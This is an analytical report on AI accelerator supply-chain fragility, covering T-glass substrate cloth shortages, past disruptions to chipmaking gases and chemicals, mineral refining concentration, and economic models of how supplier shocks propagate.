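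Materials expand by different amounts when heated. Silicon grows by about 3 parts per million for each degree Celsius, while an ordinary substrate grows by about 12. The difference in length between the two, measured from the centre of the package to its edge, is

ΔL = Δα × ΔT × L

Δα is the difference in expansion rates, ΔT the change in temperature and L the distance from the centre. Solder sets at a little over 200 °C, so the package cools by about 200 degrees afterwards. For an interposer 70 millimetres wide, L is 35 millimetres:

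ΔL = 9 × 10⁻⁶ × 200 × 35 mm ≈ 0.06 mm

The difference in shrinkage between the module and the substrate is more than half the width of a typical solder bump joining them. Because the joints keep the substrate from shrinking freely, the package bends, which can crack joints or lift the edges off their contacts. A stiffer, low-expansion substrate that grows by 7 parts per million per degree Celsius reduces the difference to about 0.03 millimetres.

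Larger packages warp more. With the same materials and thickness, the height of the bow grows with the square of the width, so a package 120 millimetres wide bows 2.25 times as much as one 80 millimetres wide. EMIB reduces one source of stress by removing the large interposer, but Intel also named warping as one of the main difficulties of its new package.

T-glass limits how much the substrate bends because it expands by only 2.8 parts per million per degree Celsius, almost the same as silicon, compared with about 5.5 for E-glass, the standard cloth in circuit boards. The resin and copper around the T-glass raise the core's overall expansion, so substrate makers add more cloth as packages grow. TrendForce's *What Is Glass Fiber Fabric and Why Is T-Glass Critical* (2025) reports that they are doubling the amount of T-glass in core layers.

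### Nittobo and the shortage of T-glass

Nittobo melts silica-rich glass in electric furnaces at 1,600 to 1,700 °C, draws it into fine yarn and weaves that into very thin cloth. Its lead comes from its own glass recipe and a method that makes yarn directly from the melt, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shortages of crucial chip packaging material threatens AI accelerator supply chains*. Prices have risen 20 to 30 percent, and delivery times for the copper-clad boards made with such cloth have grown from 8–10 weeks to more than 20.

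| Date | Planned addition |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Nan Ya Plastics, a competitor, to weave about 20 percent of Nittobo's glass cloth |
| Mid-2027 | First output from a ¥15 billion ($96 million) expansion that will up to triple capacity at Fukushima |
| 2028 | New T-glass with expansion of 2.0 parts per million |
| Fiscal 2029 | Total T-glass capacity 3.6 times the fiscal 2025 level, after a further ¥20 billion of investment |

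TrendForce expects no relief from the T-glass shortage before the mid-2027 expansion (*2026 T-Glass Supply Shortages*, 2026). Counterpoint Research estimates a 20 percent shortfall in substrates, with new plants arriving only in 2027. Wang expects glass cloth with low thermal expansion to remain in short supply throughout 2027 (*High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027*, 2026).

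The shortage may last longer than that. Nittobo's plan, described in Li (2026), *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan*, would increase capacity by about 38 percent a year from fiscal 2025 to fiscal 2029. TSMC's CoWoS capacity is due to grow by at least 50 percent in 2027, and each new package needs more cloth. AI chip designers can cover part of the gap by outbidding other buyers. Goldman Sachs expected makers of the simpler substrates used in phones and memory to run short by more than 10 percent as suppliers sent T-glass to AI customers.

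A fire or earthquake that destroyed Nittobo's Fukushima plant would be much more serious than this shortage. Strong earthquakes struck off Fukushima in 2011, 2021 and 2022. The current expansion there will have taken about two years from announcement to output, even with a site and trained staff already in place, so rebuilding would probably take at least as long. Cloth, boards and substrates already in production might last a few months. Nittobo is doubling yarn output in Taiwan, which would help after a disaster in Japan but adds to the industry's exposure to Taiwan. Accelerator output would fall steeply but might not reach zero, because substrate makers could go back to E-glass for some packages and accept more warping.

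### Why cheap materials have so few suppliers

According to heise online, a 25 percent rise in the price of T-glass would add between a few cents and a few euros to the cost of a chip. Because T-glass costs so little per chip, the market was too small to attract competitors. Nittobo's whole electronic materials business, which includes T-glass, had sales of ¥40.9 billion ($266 million) in 2025. In the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia took in that much in less than nine hours on average. A rival would have had to learn to make the glass and then wait for approvals to win a share of this small market.

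Nittobo also had reason to be careful about expanding. It had added capacity for 5G mobile networks, but demand fell short of its forecasts until AI orders arrived, according to 小島's *〈基板向けガラスクロス〉独走する日東紡* (2026). Glass furnaces are built to run continuously for years, so an idle one is costly. New core materials could also take the market before the furnaces pay for themselves. Nittobo would bear those losses, while companies selling accelerators would get most of the gains from extra cloth.

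Big customers could take on some of that risk by paying in advance or guaranteeing purchases. The Fukushima expansion costs $96 million, about three hours of Nvidia's sales. Bilal Hachemi, an analyst at the research firm Yole Group, told Tom's Hardware that Nvidia had contacted Nittobo directly and that he had never seen a chip designer approach a supplier so far upstream. Apple sent staff to Japan in autumn 2025 for the same purpose. Such deals decide who gets the scarce cloth and may pay for more furnaces, but they give no protection if the plant stops.

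Low margins are becoming a less accurate explanation for the lack of competitors. Bank of America expects the electronic materials business to earn an operating margin of nearly 48 percent by the year to March 2028, and profits of that size attract competitors. The Taiwanese companies Taiwan Glass and Fulltech have won approval from major local makers of copper-clad boards, and Nan Ya is also developing its own cloth. The trade publication DIGITIMES cautions that these companies still have to raise their yields and pass customers' tests before their plants count as usable supply.

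Those tests come one after another. The board maker approves the cloth, the substrate maker approves the board, and then the packager and the chip designer test the finished package through repeated heating and cooling. A new cloth could take a year or more to pass them all, even if nothing failed. Unitika, a smaller Japanese supplier, already sells low-expansion cloth, but mainly for the thin substrates in smartphones.

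### Glass cores

A solid sheet of glass could replace the resin and cloth in the core. Glass stays flatter than a woven core, manufacturers can adjust its thermal expansion to match the chips, and its smooth surface allows finer wiring. Intel has worked on the idea for many years, and Absolics, a subsidiary of the South Korean company SKC, has built a plant to make glass cores in the US state of Georgia.

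Glass is brittle, and copper sticks poorly to it. Drilling thousands of holes through a thin sheet can leave tiny cracks that spread when the substrate heats up or is sawn from its panel. The chip equipment and materials association SEMI (2026) expects production of glass cores to begin around 2028, for selected high-performance chips. Nittobo's new capacity will open before then, so glass cores will not end the present shortage. If they succeed, they could make T-glass unnecessary for the largest packages in the 2030s. Makers would still build the wiring on both sides of the glass with ABF or a similar film, so they would still depend on Ajinomoto.

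## Process chemicals, gases and refined minerals

Fabs use up chemicals and gases that never appear in the finished chip, and several of these each come mainly from a single country. Four sudden supply cuts since 2019 have tested how much this dependence matters: Japan's controls on chemical sales to South Korea, the loss of Ukrainian neon, a hurricane at North Carolina's quartz mines, and the loss of Qatari helium. Each time, analysts or journalists warned that fabs might stop, but no major chipmaker reported a significant loss of output.

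### What the materials do

| Material | Use | Main sources | Do AI accelerators need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV photoresist | Light-sensitive coating for the finest layers | Four Japanese firms | Yes, for every EUV layer |
| Hydrogen fluoride | Cleans wafers and removes silicon oxide | Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, China | Yes, at many steps |
| Silicon wafers | Base of the chip | Five firms | Yes |
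| High-purity quartz | Crucibles for melting silicon | Spruce Pine, North Carolina | Indirectly, through the wafer |
| Neon | Main gas in DUV lasers | China, South Korea, Ukraine, Russia and others | Yes, for DUV layers |
| Helium | Cools wafers, reveals leaks | United States, Qatar | Yes, at many steps |
| Gallium | Power, radio and optical chips | China | Not in the processor, but in parts around it |
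| Germanium | Faster transistors, optical fibre | Mainly China | Yes, in traces |

EUV photoresist is the hardest of these to replace. Photon energy rises as wavelength falls, so an EUV photon carries about 14 times as much energy as one from a 193-nanometre laser (193 / 13.5 ≈ 14). The same dose of light therefore contains a fourteenth as many photons, and random variation in where they land roughens the edges of the printed lines. Resist makers adjust the formula to limit this, and each fab then tunes its exposure, baking and etching to one product. JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm make nearly all EUV resist. Samsung approved one from a South Korean firm, Dongjin Semichem, in 2022. Resist lasts only months, so a fab cannot stockpile years of supply.

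According to Akimitsu, five companies (Shin-Etsu and Sumco in Japan, GlobalWafers in Taiwan, Siltronic in Germany and SK Siltron in South Korea) hold about 90 percent of the wafer market. They melt silicon at more than 1,400 °C in a quartz crucible and slowly pull a single crystal out of the melt. The crucible's inner surface dissolves during the process, and any metal in the quartz ends up in the crystal, so the quartz must be exceptionally pure.

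Chip fabs use helium mainly for cooling. Etching takes place in a near-vacuum, where heat passes poorly from the wafer to the cold plate beneath it. The etching machine fills the narrow gap between them with helium, which conducts heat well and is inert. Fabs also use helium to find leaks in vacuum chambers and to carry reactive gases. Deep etching takes a lot of helium, so memory plants are heavy users. TrendForce's *Asia Chipmakers Move to Tackle Helium Strain as Intel Gains Relative Buffer* (2026) cites a report that TSMC's CoWoS lines are among the most helium-sensitive processes.

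The processor needs no gallium, but the data centre does, because some of its optical-link lasers and power converters use gallium arsenide or gallium nitride. The processor does contain germanium, in the thin silicon-germanium layers of its leading-edge transistors. A layer 100 nanometres thick and 30 percent germanium would hold about a hundredth of a gram across a 12-inch wafer. Even if fabs wasted nine tenths of the germanium they bought, all the world's 3- to 5-nanometre wafers would use less than half a tonne a year, out of a world output of well over 100 tonnes.

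### Japan's controls on sales to South Korea, 2019

In the first five months of 2019, South Korea bought about 92 percent of its imported photoresist and 44 percent of its imported hydrogen fluoride from Japan. On 4 July, during a dispute over Koreans forced to work for Japanese companies in the Second World War, Japan ended the general licences that covered these exports. Each contract now needed its own permit, which could take 90 days. Japan cited security concerns. Estimates of South Korean chipmakers' stocks of these chemicals ranged from one to three months.

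Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell to zero in August. Japanese officials approved a first shipment of photoresist after about five weeks and a first shipment of hydrogen fluoride gas at the end of August, but did not approve the liquid form until November. Samsung also bought EUV resist from a JSR venture in Belgium. Neither Samsung nor SK Hynix reported lost production.

South Korean suppliers such as Soulbrain then expanded their purification of hydrogen fluoride, and imports from Japan fell from $67 million in 2018 to about $9 million in 2020. Hydrogen fluoride is a simple compound, and a fab that can verify its purity can change supplier. But Japan still provided more than three quarters of South Korea's photoresist imports in 2022, the year before it lifted the controls. The fabs kept running through the summer of 2019 because Japan continued to sell them resist,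 so the episode is weak evidence of what a real halt would do.

### Ukrainian neon, 2022

Before Russia's invasion in February 2022, two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, made about half of the world's semiconductor-grade neon. They purified crude gas that steelworks, many of them Russian, collected while separating oxygen from air. Both companies stopped production when the war began. The materials consultancy TECHCET thought the largest chipmakers might have at least two months of neon in stock, and smaller ones less.

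Neon in China already cost about four times as much in late February as it had the previous October, and the price kept rising in March. Chinese gas companies sold more. The South Korean steelmaker POSCO had started recovering neon at its Gwangyang works that January, and by October SK Hynix was buying about 40 percent of its neon from domestic producers. Fabs also needed less neon than before. Its price had risen about sevenfold after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and the makers of DUV lasers had responded with systems that replaced the gas less often or recycled it.

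Ukrainian and Russian output was still limited in 2025, and most new plants are in Asia (Goodin 2026, *Helium and Rare Gases*). The United States imported 52 percent of the neon it used that year, up from 33 percent in 2021.

### The Spruce Pine quartz mines, 2024

Estimates of Spruce Pine's share of crucible-grade quartz range from 70 to 90 percent. The two companies that mine it, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, stopped work on 26 September 2024 as Hurricane Helene approached. The storm dropped about 60 centimetres of rain, cut the power and washed out roads and the railway, but it did less damage to the mines and plants than to the town. Sibelco restarted about two weeks later, and The Quartz Corp also resumed production within weeks.

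A longer halt would have taken months to affect the fabs, because each company in the chain holds stock. If the mining companies, crucible makers, wafer makers and chipmakers each held two months' worth (an invented figure), the fabs would run out after eight months. Wafer stocks were also unusually large in 2024 after a slump in chip sales. But a two-week stoppage is too short to show what would happen if the mines were lost for a year or two. Crucible makers could then save the best quartz for the inner surface, which touches the silicon, or switch to more expensive synthetic quartz. Solar panel makers, who use the same quartz for cheaper silicon, would probably run short before chipmakers.

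### Helium, 2026

Helium occurs in some natural gas fields, and producers separate it when they process the gas. According to Goodin, world output in 2025 was about 190 million cubic metres, including 81 million from the United States, 63 million from Qatar, 18 million from Russia and 11 million from Algeria. Those shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 3,050, lower than HBM's.

Qatar stopped liquefying gas at Ras Laffan, its main gas complex, on 2 March because of Iranian drone attacks. Chan (2026), in *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar*, reports that further strikes that month caused damage that will take years to repair and will reduce Qatar's helium exports by 14 percent. This lasting loss is only about 5 percent of world output. The rest of Qatar's helium was unavailable because the plant had stopped and ships could not leave through the Strait of Hormuz. About 200 of the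 insulated containers that carry liquid helium, worth roughly $1 million each, were stuck in the region. These containers keep helium liquid for 35 to 48 days, after which it warms up and escapes as gas.

The chipmaking countries of East Asia depended on Qatar to very different degrees:

| Buyer | Share from Qatar, 2025 | Reported stocks, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | about 88% | More than two months at TSMC |
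| South Korea | 64.7% | About four months |
| Japan | about 37% | Enough until early May |

Reports differ on how much of Taiwan's helium comes from Qatar. Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, gives nearly 88 percent, up from 46 percent four years earlier, but other reports give lower figures. Hsiao's figure covers imports of all rare gases, and customs tariffs list helium under one heading with neon, krypton and xenon. Qatar sells hardly any of the other gases, so its share of Taiwan's helium alone was at least as high as Hsiao's figure, unless the statistics misstate where the gas came from.

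In an early forecast in March, DW's *Iran war triggers helium shortage, hits semiconductor supply* (2026) warned of slower chip production worldwide, and Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* judged fabs to be "weeks away from feeling it". The second article cites Richard Brook, a consultant who thought chipmakers could store about six weeks of helium. He may have meant liquid helium in its containers. Helium gas in tanks leaks at only 0.1 to 1 percent a month, according to an estimate in Scientific American, and after the pandemic chipmakers had moved from holding a few days' stock to stockpiling.

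Spot prices for helium doubled within weeks, but spot sales are only about 2 percent of the trade. Most buyers pay contract prices, which rose more slowly. Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, raised its helium prices by an average of just over 30 percent from July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026). TrendForce estimates that helium makes up less than 1 percent of the cost of making a wafer, so chipmakers could easily absorb the increase.

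Chipmakers use about a quarter of the world's helium, according to Petroni and Orru in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*. That is roughly 48 million cubic metres a year, and without Qatar the world still produced about 127 million. If chipmakers kept their full supply and nobody drew on stocks, everyone else would have had 44 percent less. In past shortages, chipmakers outbid drug companies and medical imaging providers, according to Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry*. Helium is also easier to replace in some uses than in others, since hydrogen can lift some balloons and argon can replace helium in welding.

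Underground storage eased the helium shortage. Last year the gas company Linde opened a salt cavern at Beaumont, Texas, that can hold more than 3 billion cubic feet (about 83 million cubic metres), more than Qatar produced in 2025. It is unclear how full the cavern was in March. Air Products, another gas company, drew on its own cavern at Beaumont to keep supplying customers.

TSMC's leading fabs recycle 80 to 90 percent of their helium, according to TrendForce, so they buy only 10 to 20 percent of what they use. Raising recovery from 80 to 90 percent halves a fab's purchases and doubles how long a given stock lasts.

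The largest adjustment was a switch to American helium. Linde and Air Products signed further long-term contracts with Samsung and SK Hynix, which accepted higher prices. *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026) uses customs data to show that the United States was the leading supplier to all three by July. It was already Japan's leading supplier in 2025, with about 60 percent of imports.

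Wang (2026) points out in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* that, with Qatar's supply cut off, the United States produces nearly two thirds of the world's remaining helium, or about three quarters excluding Russian gas. If American exports stopped while Hormuz was still closed, producers outside the United States, Qatar and Russia would have less than 30 million cubic metres a year to sell. That is well below what chipmakers use, so they could no longer get enough by outbidding other buyers.

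Two other governments restricted helium exports. Russia imposed temporary controls in April, and China imposed a temporary ban on 10 July. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, interprets the ban as a sign that Beijing expected a long disruption. The direct effect on chipmakers elsewhere was probably small, because China produces under 2 percent of the world's helium and the United States and the European Union had already banned imports from Russia.

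On 23 October the US Department of Energy added helium to its list of critical materials, which gives producers better access to federal finance. Audrey Robertson, the official in charge, called helium a component that "could be a single point of failure" (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*). Qatari helium was not a single point of failure in 2026 by the test that compares time to recover with time to survive, because chip production continued without it for more than eight months. The US government can no longer draw on its own helium reserve, which it finished selling in 2024.

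No reports have emerged of fabs losing output for lack of helium. TSMC, Infineon and STMicroelectronics all reported little or no effect, and in July Wang found no broad disruption in Taiwan, South Korea or Japan. A chemist interviewed in November for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had heard of no plant closures. The nearest thing to a shortage in that article is at Polar Semiconductor, a Minnesota chipmaker, where one of three helium suppliers had restricted deliveries. Companies rarely publicise small losses, so a few delayed wafer lots could have gone unnoticed.

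The disruption continues. Sergie (2026), in *Qatar is ramping up liquefied natural gas exports as prices surge*, counts at least 20 LNG shipments through Hormuz between early September and 20 October, about as many as Qatar used to send in a week. Some helium should become available as the plants run again, but it travels in containers on other ships. In November, Marketplace still described about 30 percent of world helium supply as cut off.

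### Why the forecasts of stopped fabs failed

The forecasters took the lost share of supply, set it against the chipmakers' stocks and assumed that the remaining supply would go to the same buyers as before. It did not, because a chipmaker will pay almost any price for an input that costs it so little. Let L be the share of world supply that disappears and S the share that chipmakers use. Even with no stocks at all, they can buy everything they need as long as

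L + S < 1

For helium the sum was about 0.33 + 0.25 = 0.58. Neon was tighter. TECHCET put chipmakers' use at about 540 tonnes in 2021, roughly three quarters of Goodin's figure for world output in 2024, and the loss of Ukraine's supply removed 40 to 50 percent. Those shares add up to more than 1, so chipmakers could not have kept every fab supplied just by outbidding other buyers. They also needed the extra Chinese and South Korean output, recycling and stocks. This is a rough estimate because the figures for neon use and output come from different years.

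A second condition was that the materials were standard. Helium from Texas can replace helium from Qatar once a fab has checked it for impurities. That is also why buyers quickly found new suppliers of hydrogen fluoride but not of photoresist. Losing a material is most likely to stop a fab when one firm developed the formula and its customers built their processes around it, as with EUV resist or the ABF film in substrates. None of the four cases cut off such a material for long.

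Stocks mattered because they covered the weeks or few months it took to rearrange supply. In 2019 and 2024 the original supplier resumed deliveries within that time. In 2022 and 2026 it did not, and other producers had to fill the gap from existing plants, caverns and ships. If anyone had needed to build a new gas plant first, stocks of two to four months would have run out.

Each of the four disruptions also affected only one or two materials, and the fabs and the routes to them stayed open. South Korea depends on the Middle East for more than a dozen chipmaking materials and items of equipment, according to the Oman Observer. A war that cut off many of these at once, or a blockade around the fabs, would be much harder to withstand.

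Firms that changed suppliers usually still relied on only a few. Neon production moved towards Asia and helium purchases towards the United States, which leaves chipmakers exposed to a different country's decisions.

### Why refining is more concentrated than mining

Gallium does not meet the condition that saved the helium buyers, because China makes 99 percent of it. Akimitsu finds the same pattern, in a milder form, across minerals that computing and its power supply depend on:

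| Mineral | Index for mining, by country | Index for refining, by country |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | 1,206 | 2,584 |
| Cobalt | 5,562 | 6,241 |
| Rare earths | 5,054 | 8,100 |
| Graphite | 6,114 | 8,649 |
| Gallium | None mined on its own | 9,804 |

Most ores occur in many countries, but they can be refined wherever power, chemicals and permits are cheap, and large refineries have lower costs per tonne. China built so much refining capacity that prices fell and competitors abroad closed. For every mineral with reported reserves, Akimitsu finds that concentration by country is lowest for reserves and highest for refining, and concludes that the dependence comes from past investment and that further investment could undo it.

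Gallium shows how a plentiful element can end up with one producer. Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains about 50 grams of gallium per tonne (Schnebele, 2026, *Gallium*), and refineries can extract it from the liquor left over when they turn bauxite into alumina. A tonne of alumina takes roughly two tonnes of bauxite, so a refinery that recovered 40 percent of the gallium, an assumed rate, would get 40 grams per tonne of alumina, worth about $23 at the 2025 US import price. The alumina itself sells for several hundred dollars, and few refinery managers outside China have thought the extra equipment worthwhile.

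Yet the quantities are small enough that a few plants could change the market. At the same assumed rate, one refinery making 2 million tonnes of alumina a year would yield 80 tonnes of gallium, four times what the United States uses and about 9 percent of world output. Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany stopped producing gallium between 2013 and 2016, and Schnebele estimates that countries that no longer produce it still have about 100 tonnes of annual capacity.

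Price is the main obstacle to reopening gallium production outside China. China has restricted gallium exports since 2023, but its producers made about 900 tonnes in 2025 and had capacity for 1,600. If the government allowed it, they could flood the market and push prices low enough to ruin a new competitor. Companies have announced projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea, and in November 2025 the US Department of War awarded $29.9 million for a demonstration plant in Louisiana that would recover gallium from industrial waste.

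## How the loss of one supplier spreads, and what buffers and second sources buy

An accelerator needs a fixed set of parts, and extra units of one part cannot make up for a lack of another. Economists call this production with fixed proportions. If L, P and H are the numbers of accelerators for which a designer has logic dies, packaging capacity and HBM, output Y is the smallest of the three:

Y = min(L, P, H)

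Suppose that in a normal week a designer could get enough logic for 130 accelerators, packaging for 110 and HBM for 100 (invented figures). It ships 100, because HBM is the limit. The table shows the effect of cutting each input by 40 percent, one at a time.

| Input cut by 40 percent | What remains | Accelerators shipped | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 78 | 78 | 22% |
| Packaging | 66 | 66 | 34% |
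| HBM | 60 | 60 | 40% |

The same cut in supply reduces output more when the input is already closer to being the bottleneck. The slack in logic represents wafers that accelerator designers could get by outbidding phone makers. If an earthquake cut logic and packaging together, the designer would ship 66 accelerators, and restoring logic alone would not increase shipments.

Most economic models instead let producers partly replace a scarce input with more of the others. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily they can do so. It is 0 for fixed proportions and 1 in the common textbook case, named Cobb-Douglas after two economists. If a fraction q of the usual supply remains, the input's share of cost is θ, and everything else stays the same, output relative to normal is

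Y = [θq^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

At σ = 1 this becomes q^θ. The next table shows how much output falls when 40 percent of the input disappears (q = 0.6).

| Elasticity of substitution | Input with two thirds of cost (like HBM) | Input with a thousandth of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 37% | 1% |
| 1 | 29% | 0.05% |

Even a very limited ability to substitute removes almost all of the damage from losing a cheap input, while the damage from losing an expensive one hardly depends on the elasticity of substitution. It therefore matters a great deal whether substrate makers can go back to ordinary glass cloth for some packages, or a fab can adapt to another photoresist within months.

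### What natural disasters do to a supplier's customers

Disasters strike suppliers for reasons unrelated to their customers' business, so they allow a fairly clean test of how far losses spread. Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, followed 2,051 listed US companies through 41 disasters between 1978 and 2013, each of which lasted less than 30 days and did more than $1 billion of damage. They identified supply links from company reports, in which US rules require listed firms to name any customer that accounts for more than 10 percent of their sales. They left out customers based within 300 miles of the supplier because the disaster might have hit them directly.

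The suppliers' sales growth fell by 3 to 5 percentage points for three quarters. Their customers' growth fell by 2 to 3 points, with the largest drop about a year after the disaster, although those suppliers accounted for only about 2.5 percent of the customers' cost of goods sold. If an input that makes up 2.5 percent of costs shrinks by 4 percent, output falls by about 0.1 percent under the Cobb-Douglas formula and by 4 percent if inputs must be used in fixed proportions. The measured loss is much closer to the fixed-proportions figure, but the comparison is rough because 2.5 percent probably understates the suppliers' importance.

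Customers lost more when the input was more specific. Their growth fell by 4 to 5 percentage points when the supplier's industry sold mainly differentiated goods, but by 0.2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when it sold standard goods. Two other measures of specificity, research spending and patents, also showed larger losses for more specific inputs, though the gap was smaller. This fits the cases of hydrogen fluoride and helium, standard materials that chipmakers could buy elsewhere.

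Other suppliers of the same customer lost sales too, even though no disaster had hit them. Each dollar of sales that a stricken supplier lost cost its customers $2.40, and later sales did not make up the loss. Barrot and Sauvagnat studied listed firms that depend on one large buyer, which might exaggerate the effect, but they got similar results with a different set of supply links. They could locate suppliers only by their headquarters, and the resulting errors probably make the estimates too small.

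The four prefectures hit hardest by Japan's March 2011 earthquake produced only 4.6 percent of national output. To study how the disruption spread, Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) used a credit agency's records of suppliers and customers for about half of all Japanese firms, including nearly all with more than five employees. They compared firms at different distances from the disaster along the supply chain, regardless of the firms' locations.

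| Link to a firm in the disaster area | Fall in sales growth, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Its customer | 3.8 |
| Its customer's customer | 2.8 |
| Its supplier | 3.1 |
| Its supplier's supplier | 2.1 |

Firms two links from the disaster area lost about three quarters as much as firms one link away, so the damage faded slowly. Carvalho and colleagues fitted a model to these data and estimated that the disaster lowered Japan's economic growth over the following year by 0.47 percentage points. Without supply links between the disaster area and the rest of the country, the figure would have been 0.21. They also simulated a future earthquake in the Tokai region, a hub of Japanese manufacturing. They estimated a more than 50 percent chance, over 30 years, of a 0.48-point loss and a more than 10 percent chance of a loss of up to 2.17 points.

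Barrot and Sauvagnat can reproduce their results only if suppliers are hard to replace, while the Japanese estimates suggest that firms can, to a modest degree, substitute one purchased input for another. This difference may arise partly because the Japanese data cover a whole year and include many ordinary goods. HBM and CoWoS are more like the specific inputs in the American study. Neither sample includes anything like the loss of TSMC, and both studies report averages over many firms that kept operating, so they probably understate the effect such a loss would have on accelerator supply.

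### Why shocks to central suppliers do not average out

Economists long assumed that accidents at individual firms or industries hardly matter for a whole economy, because good luck in one place offsets bad luck in another. With n equally important industries and independent shocks, the swings in total output shrink in proportion to 1/√n. Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues (2012), in *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, showed that this argument fails when a few industries supply many others. In their model, if each industry's productivity has the same volatility s, total output has a volatility of

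s × √(v₁² + v₂² + … + vₙ²)

Here vᵢ is the influence of industry i on total output, counting its direct customers, their customers, and so on down the chain. The influences add up to 1, so the sum under the root is a Herfindahl-Hirschman index on a scale from 0 to 1, with influence in place of market share. If all n industries have equal influence, the sum is 1/n, which gives the old result. If one industry supplies all the others and purchased inputs make up half of every industry's costs, that supplier's influence stays near one half no matter how many industries there are.

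The US economy lies between these extremes. Acemoglu and colleagues used 1997 data on the links among 474 industries to estimate that volatility shrinks more slowly than 1/n^0.15, where n is the number of industries. At that rate, dividing an economy into a hundred times as many industries would cut volatility only to about half, compared with a tenth under the old argument. Much of the difference comes from suppliers of suppliers, which is the role ASML and Zeiss play in chips.

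The model uses the Cobb-Douglas formula, so producers can always replace part of a missing input. It also covers changes in productivity, not complete stoppages. Both features make it understate the effect of losing the central supplier for accelerators, because designers cannot replace that supplier's input within a year.

### A model in which supply collapses suddenly

Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2022), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, built a model with fixed proportions at every step. Each firm needs m different inputs and has n possible suppliers for each. A link to a supplier works with probability x, which might be below 1 because of a late shipment, a strike or a misunderstanding about specifications. Let r be the probability that a firm can produce. A given supplier then delivers with probability xr, since both the supplier and the link must work. All n suppliers of an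 input fail with probability (1 − xr)ⁿ, and the firm needs at least one working supplier for each of its m inputs:

r = (1 − (1 − xr)ⁿ)^m

The same r appears on both sides because in a long chain a firm and its suppliers are in the same position. With m = n = 2, write s for √r, and for r above 0 the equation reduces to 1 = 2xs − x²s³. This has a solution with s between 0 and 1 only if x is at least 27/32, or about 0.844. At x = 27/32, s = 8/9 and r = 64/81, about 79 percent. Just below that value of x, the only solution of the original equation is r = 0, so a tiny weakening of the links stops production altogether.

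That collapse requires an infinitely long chain. Applying the formula tier by tier, starting from raw materials that are always available, gives the share of firms that can produce in shorter chains:

| Probability that a link works (x) | 5 tiers | 10 tiers | Unlimited tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 0.90 | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 27/32 ≈ 0.844 | 88% | 85% | 79% |
| 0.84 | 87% | 83% | 0% |
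| 0.80 | 74% | 42% | 0% |

Chip supply chains probably have closer to five or ten specialised tiers, in which case output falls gradually at first and then faster as the links get worse, rather than collapsing all at once. Output can therefore still be high shortly before it drops sharply. At ten tiers, lowering x from 0.95 to 0.90 reduces output by 2 points, while lowering it from 0.85 to 0.80 reduces it by about 45.

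Several of the model's assumptions fit accelerators badly. The model has very many small firms, so it predicts what share of them can produce. Accelerators depend on a few large firms, and the loss of TSMC would be an all-or-nothing event. Links in the model fail independently, but an earthquake in Taiwan would break many at once. The model also gives every input at least two suppliers, while EUV machines have only one. If one of the two inputs had a single supplier at every tier, a very long chain would fail for any x below 1. Finally, the model leaves out inventories and time, so it gives the same result for a week's interruption as for a year's.

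Other results carry over better. Sudden collapses still occur in Elliott and Golub's (2022) version of the model, in which the firms themselves fail. Elliott and colleagues also find that, when products differ in how many inputs and suppliers they have, a product on the edge of collapse puts every product that depends on it, directly or indirectly, on the edge too. A second source for HBM therefore does little to protect an accelerator whose substrate supply is about to fail.

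### Time to recover and time to survive

Over three years of work with Ford, Simchi-Levi and colleagues developed a method that accounts for stocks and repair times. They removed one supplier site at a time from a computer model of the company's supply chain and kept it closed for its time to recover. They then calculated the production plan that lost the least, using stocks, other suppliers and changes in which vehicles to build. A related calculation gave how long Ford could withstand each closure (the time to survive). Any one of about 60 percent of direct suppliers' sites could close without costing Ford any profit, while closing any one of about 2 percent would cost it a great deal.

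The method requires a map of the supply chain, which few companies have. After the 2011 earthquake, Toyota traced its suppliers as far as the tenth tier and identified 400,000 items, but its map was still incomplete, according to reporting that Elliott and colleagues cite.

A simplified version works without a full map. If s is the share of output that stops once the stocks run out, then

lost output = s × (time to recover − time to survive)

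The table applies it to three points in the accelerator supply chain. Asterisks mark assumptions, and the other figures come from the estimates for Nvidia, packaging and memory in earlier sections.

| What stops | Time to recover | Time to survive | Share of accelerator output lost | Loss, in weeks of normal output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of TSMC's packaging in Taiwan | 78 weeks* | 7 weeks | 90% | 64 |
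| One HBM site behind 30 percent of supply | 26 weeks* | 6 weeks* | 26% | 5 |
| Nittobo's Fukushima glass cloth plant | 104 weeks* | 13 weeks* | 60%* | 55 |

On these assumptions, losing one glass cloth plant would do nearly as much damage as losing every packaging line TSMC has in Taiwan. That result depends heavily on how quickly rivals could qualify enough cloth. If they did so within a year, the loss would fall to 23 weeks. The loss from the HBM site would be about 12 weeks if it had to start again from blank wafers and needed a year to recover. In the formula, an extra week of stock reduces the loss exactly as much as recovering a week sooner, so very different remedies can be compared.

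### What stocks, second sources and duplicate plants cost

Stocks of finished accelerators are expensive to hold. At the margins of early 2026, thirteen weeks of Nvidia's sales cost about $17 billion to produce. Assuming that financing, storage and obsolescence cost 25 percent of that a year (Nvidia replaces its flagship annually, so stock loses value quickly), holding thirteen weeks of stock would cost about $4.3 billion a year and protect roughly $51 billion of gross profit. This would pay off financially for Nvidia only if the chance of a complete supply stop lasting at least a quarter exceeded about 8 percent a year.

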